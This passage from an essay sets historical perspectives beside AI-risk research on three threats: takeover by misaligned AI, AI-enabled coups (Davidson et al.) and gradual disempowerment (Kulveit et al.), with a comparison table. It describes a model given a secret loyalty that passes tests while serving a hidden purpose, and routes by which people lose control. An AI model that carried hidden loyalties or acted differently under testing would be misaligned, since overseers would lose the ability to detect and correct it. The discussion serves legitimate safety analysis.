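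The historians' better reply is that "control" always means control by someone. Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which even the president could no more stop the machines than an ordinary person could stop the US military. But ordinary people already can't stop the US military, and the families in Minab couldn't. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would leave everyone else in much the same position. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) takes a popular version of this view. He fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears AI itself. He has good reason to fear such people, but the danger they pose doesn't make the machines any safer.

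The same reply applies to the evidence about AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. So outsiders who want to know how quickly AI is speeding up AI research depend on what a company in a commercial race will let them see, much as historians of the Cold War have often had to work from redacted files.

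### Where the two dangers meet

An army consists of people, and they can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this kind of dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A small group has always needed many others to seize power and hold it, and capable AI could do the work of those others. They describe three ways this might happen:

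- The head of a government or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- Someone with access to a model's training gives it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on when it helps to build later models.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

This is a clear case of danger from command, because the coup succeeds only if the machines obey. Yet a model with a secret loyalty would look just like a misaligned one from outside, since it would behave well in tests while serving a purpose its users didn't know about. Methods for finding hidden goals would therefore help against both dangers. Methods that only make models more obedient would help the plotters, so Davidson and his co-authors also want models to refuse to assist a coup. Somebody then has to define a coup and ensure that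 this refusal doesn't stop people from correcting or shutting down the model.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a loss of control without plotters or a rebellion. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in that position. A company or country that kept people in charge might also lose to competitors that didn't. These effects could reinforce each other, as when AI-run businesses use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

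| | Takeover by misaligned AI | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the machines obey people? | No | Yes, a small group | Perhaps, each its own owner |
| Who ends up with power? | The machines | The small group | Possibly nobody in particular |
| How fast might it happen? | Suddenly or in stages | Within days or months | Over years or decades |

Much of this is familiar to historians. Soviet managers and ministries could obstruct Glushkov's network because the state needed them, and their reports were false because they had interests of their own. A ministry staffed by AI might not obstruct such a project at all. Farrell and Shalizi's idea of AI as a social technology also applies here, since Kulveit and his colleagues are writing about institutions too. But Kulveit and his colleagues add a step the historians mostly leave out, in which the institution stops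 needing people and then stops responding to them.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks this kind of change is likelier than a takeover. Today's agents are capable but unreliable, and that gap protects people for now. He expects companies to close it mostly by rebuilding human work around what AI can do. The resulting office would exclude everything its computers can't handle, a pattern familiar from Edwards's work.

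Both 2025 works are arguments about what could happen, supported by historical comparisons rather than a completed case. One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people with loyal and capable AI advisers would see the problem coming and act together to stop it. They might, but each of them would still gain by handing a little more work to AI, and the people with the least to offer an employer would probably also have the worst advisers.
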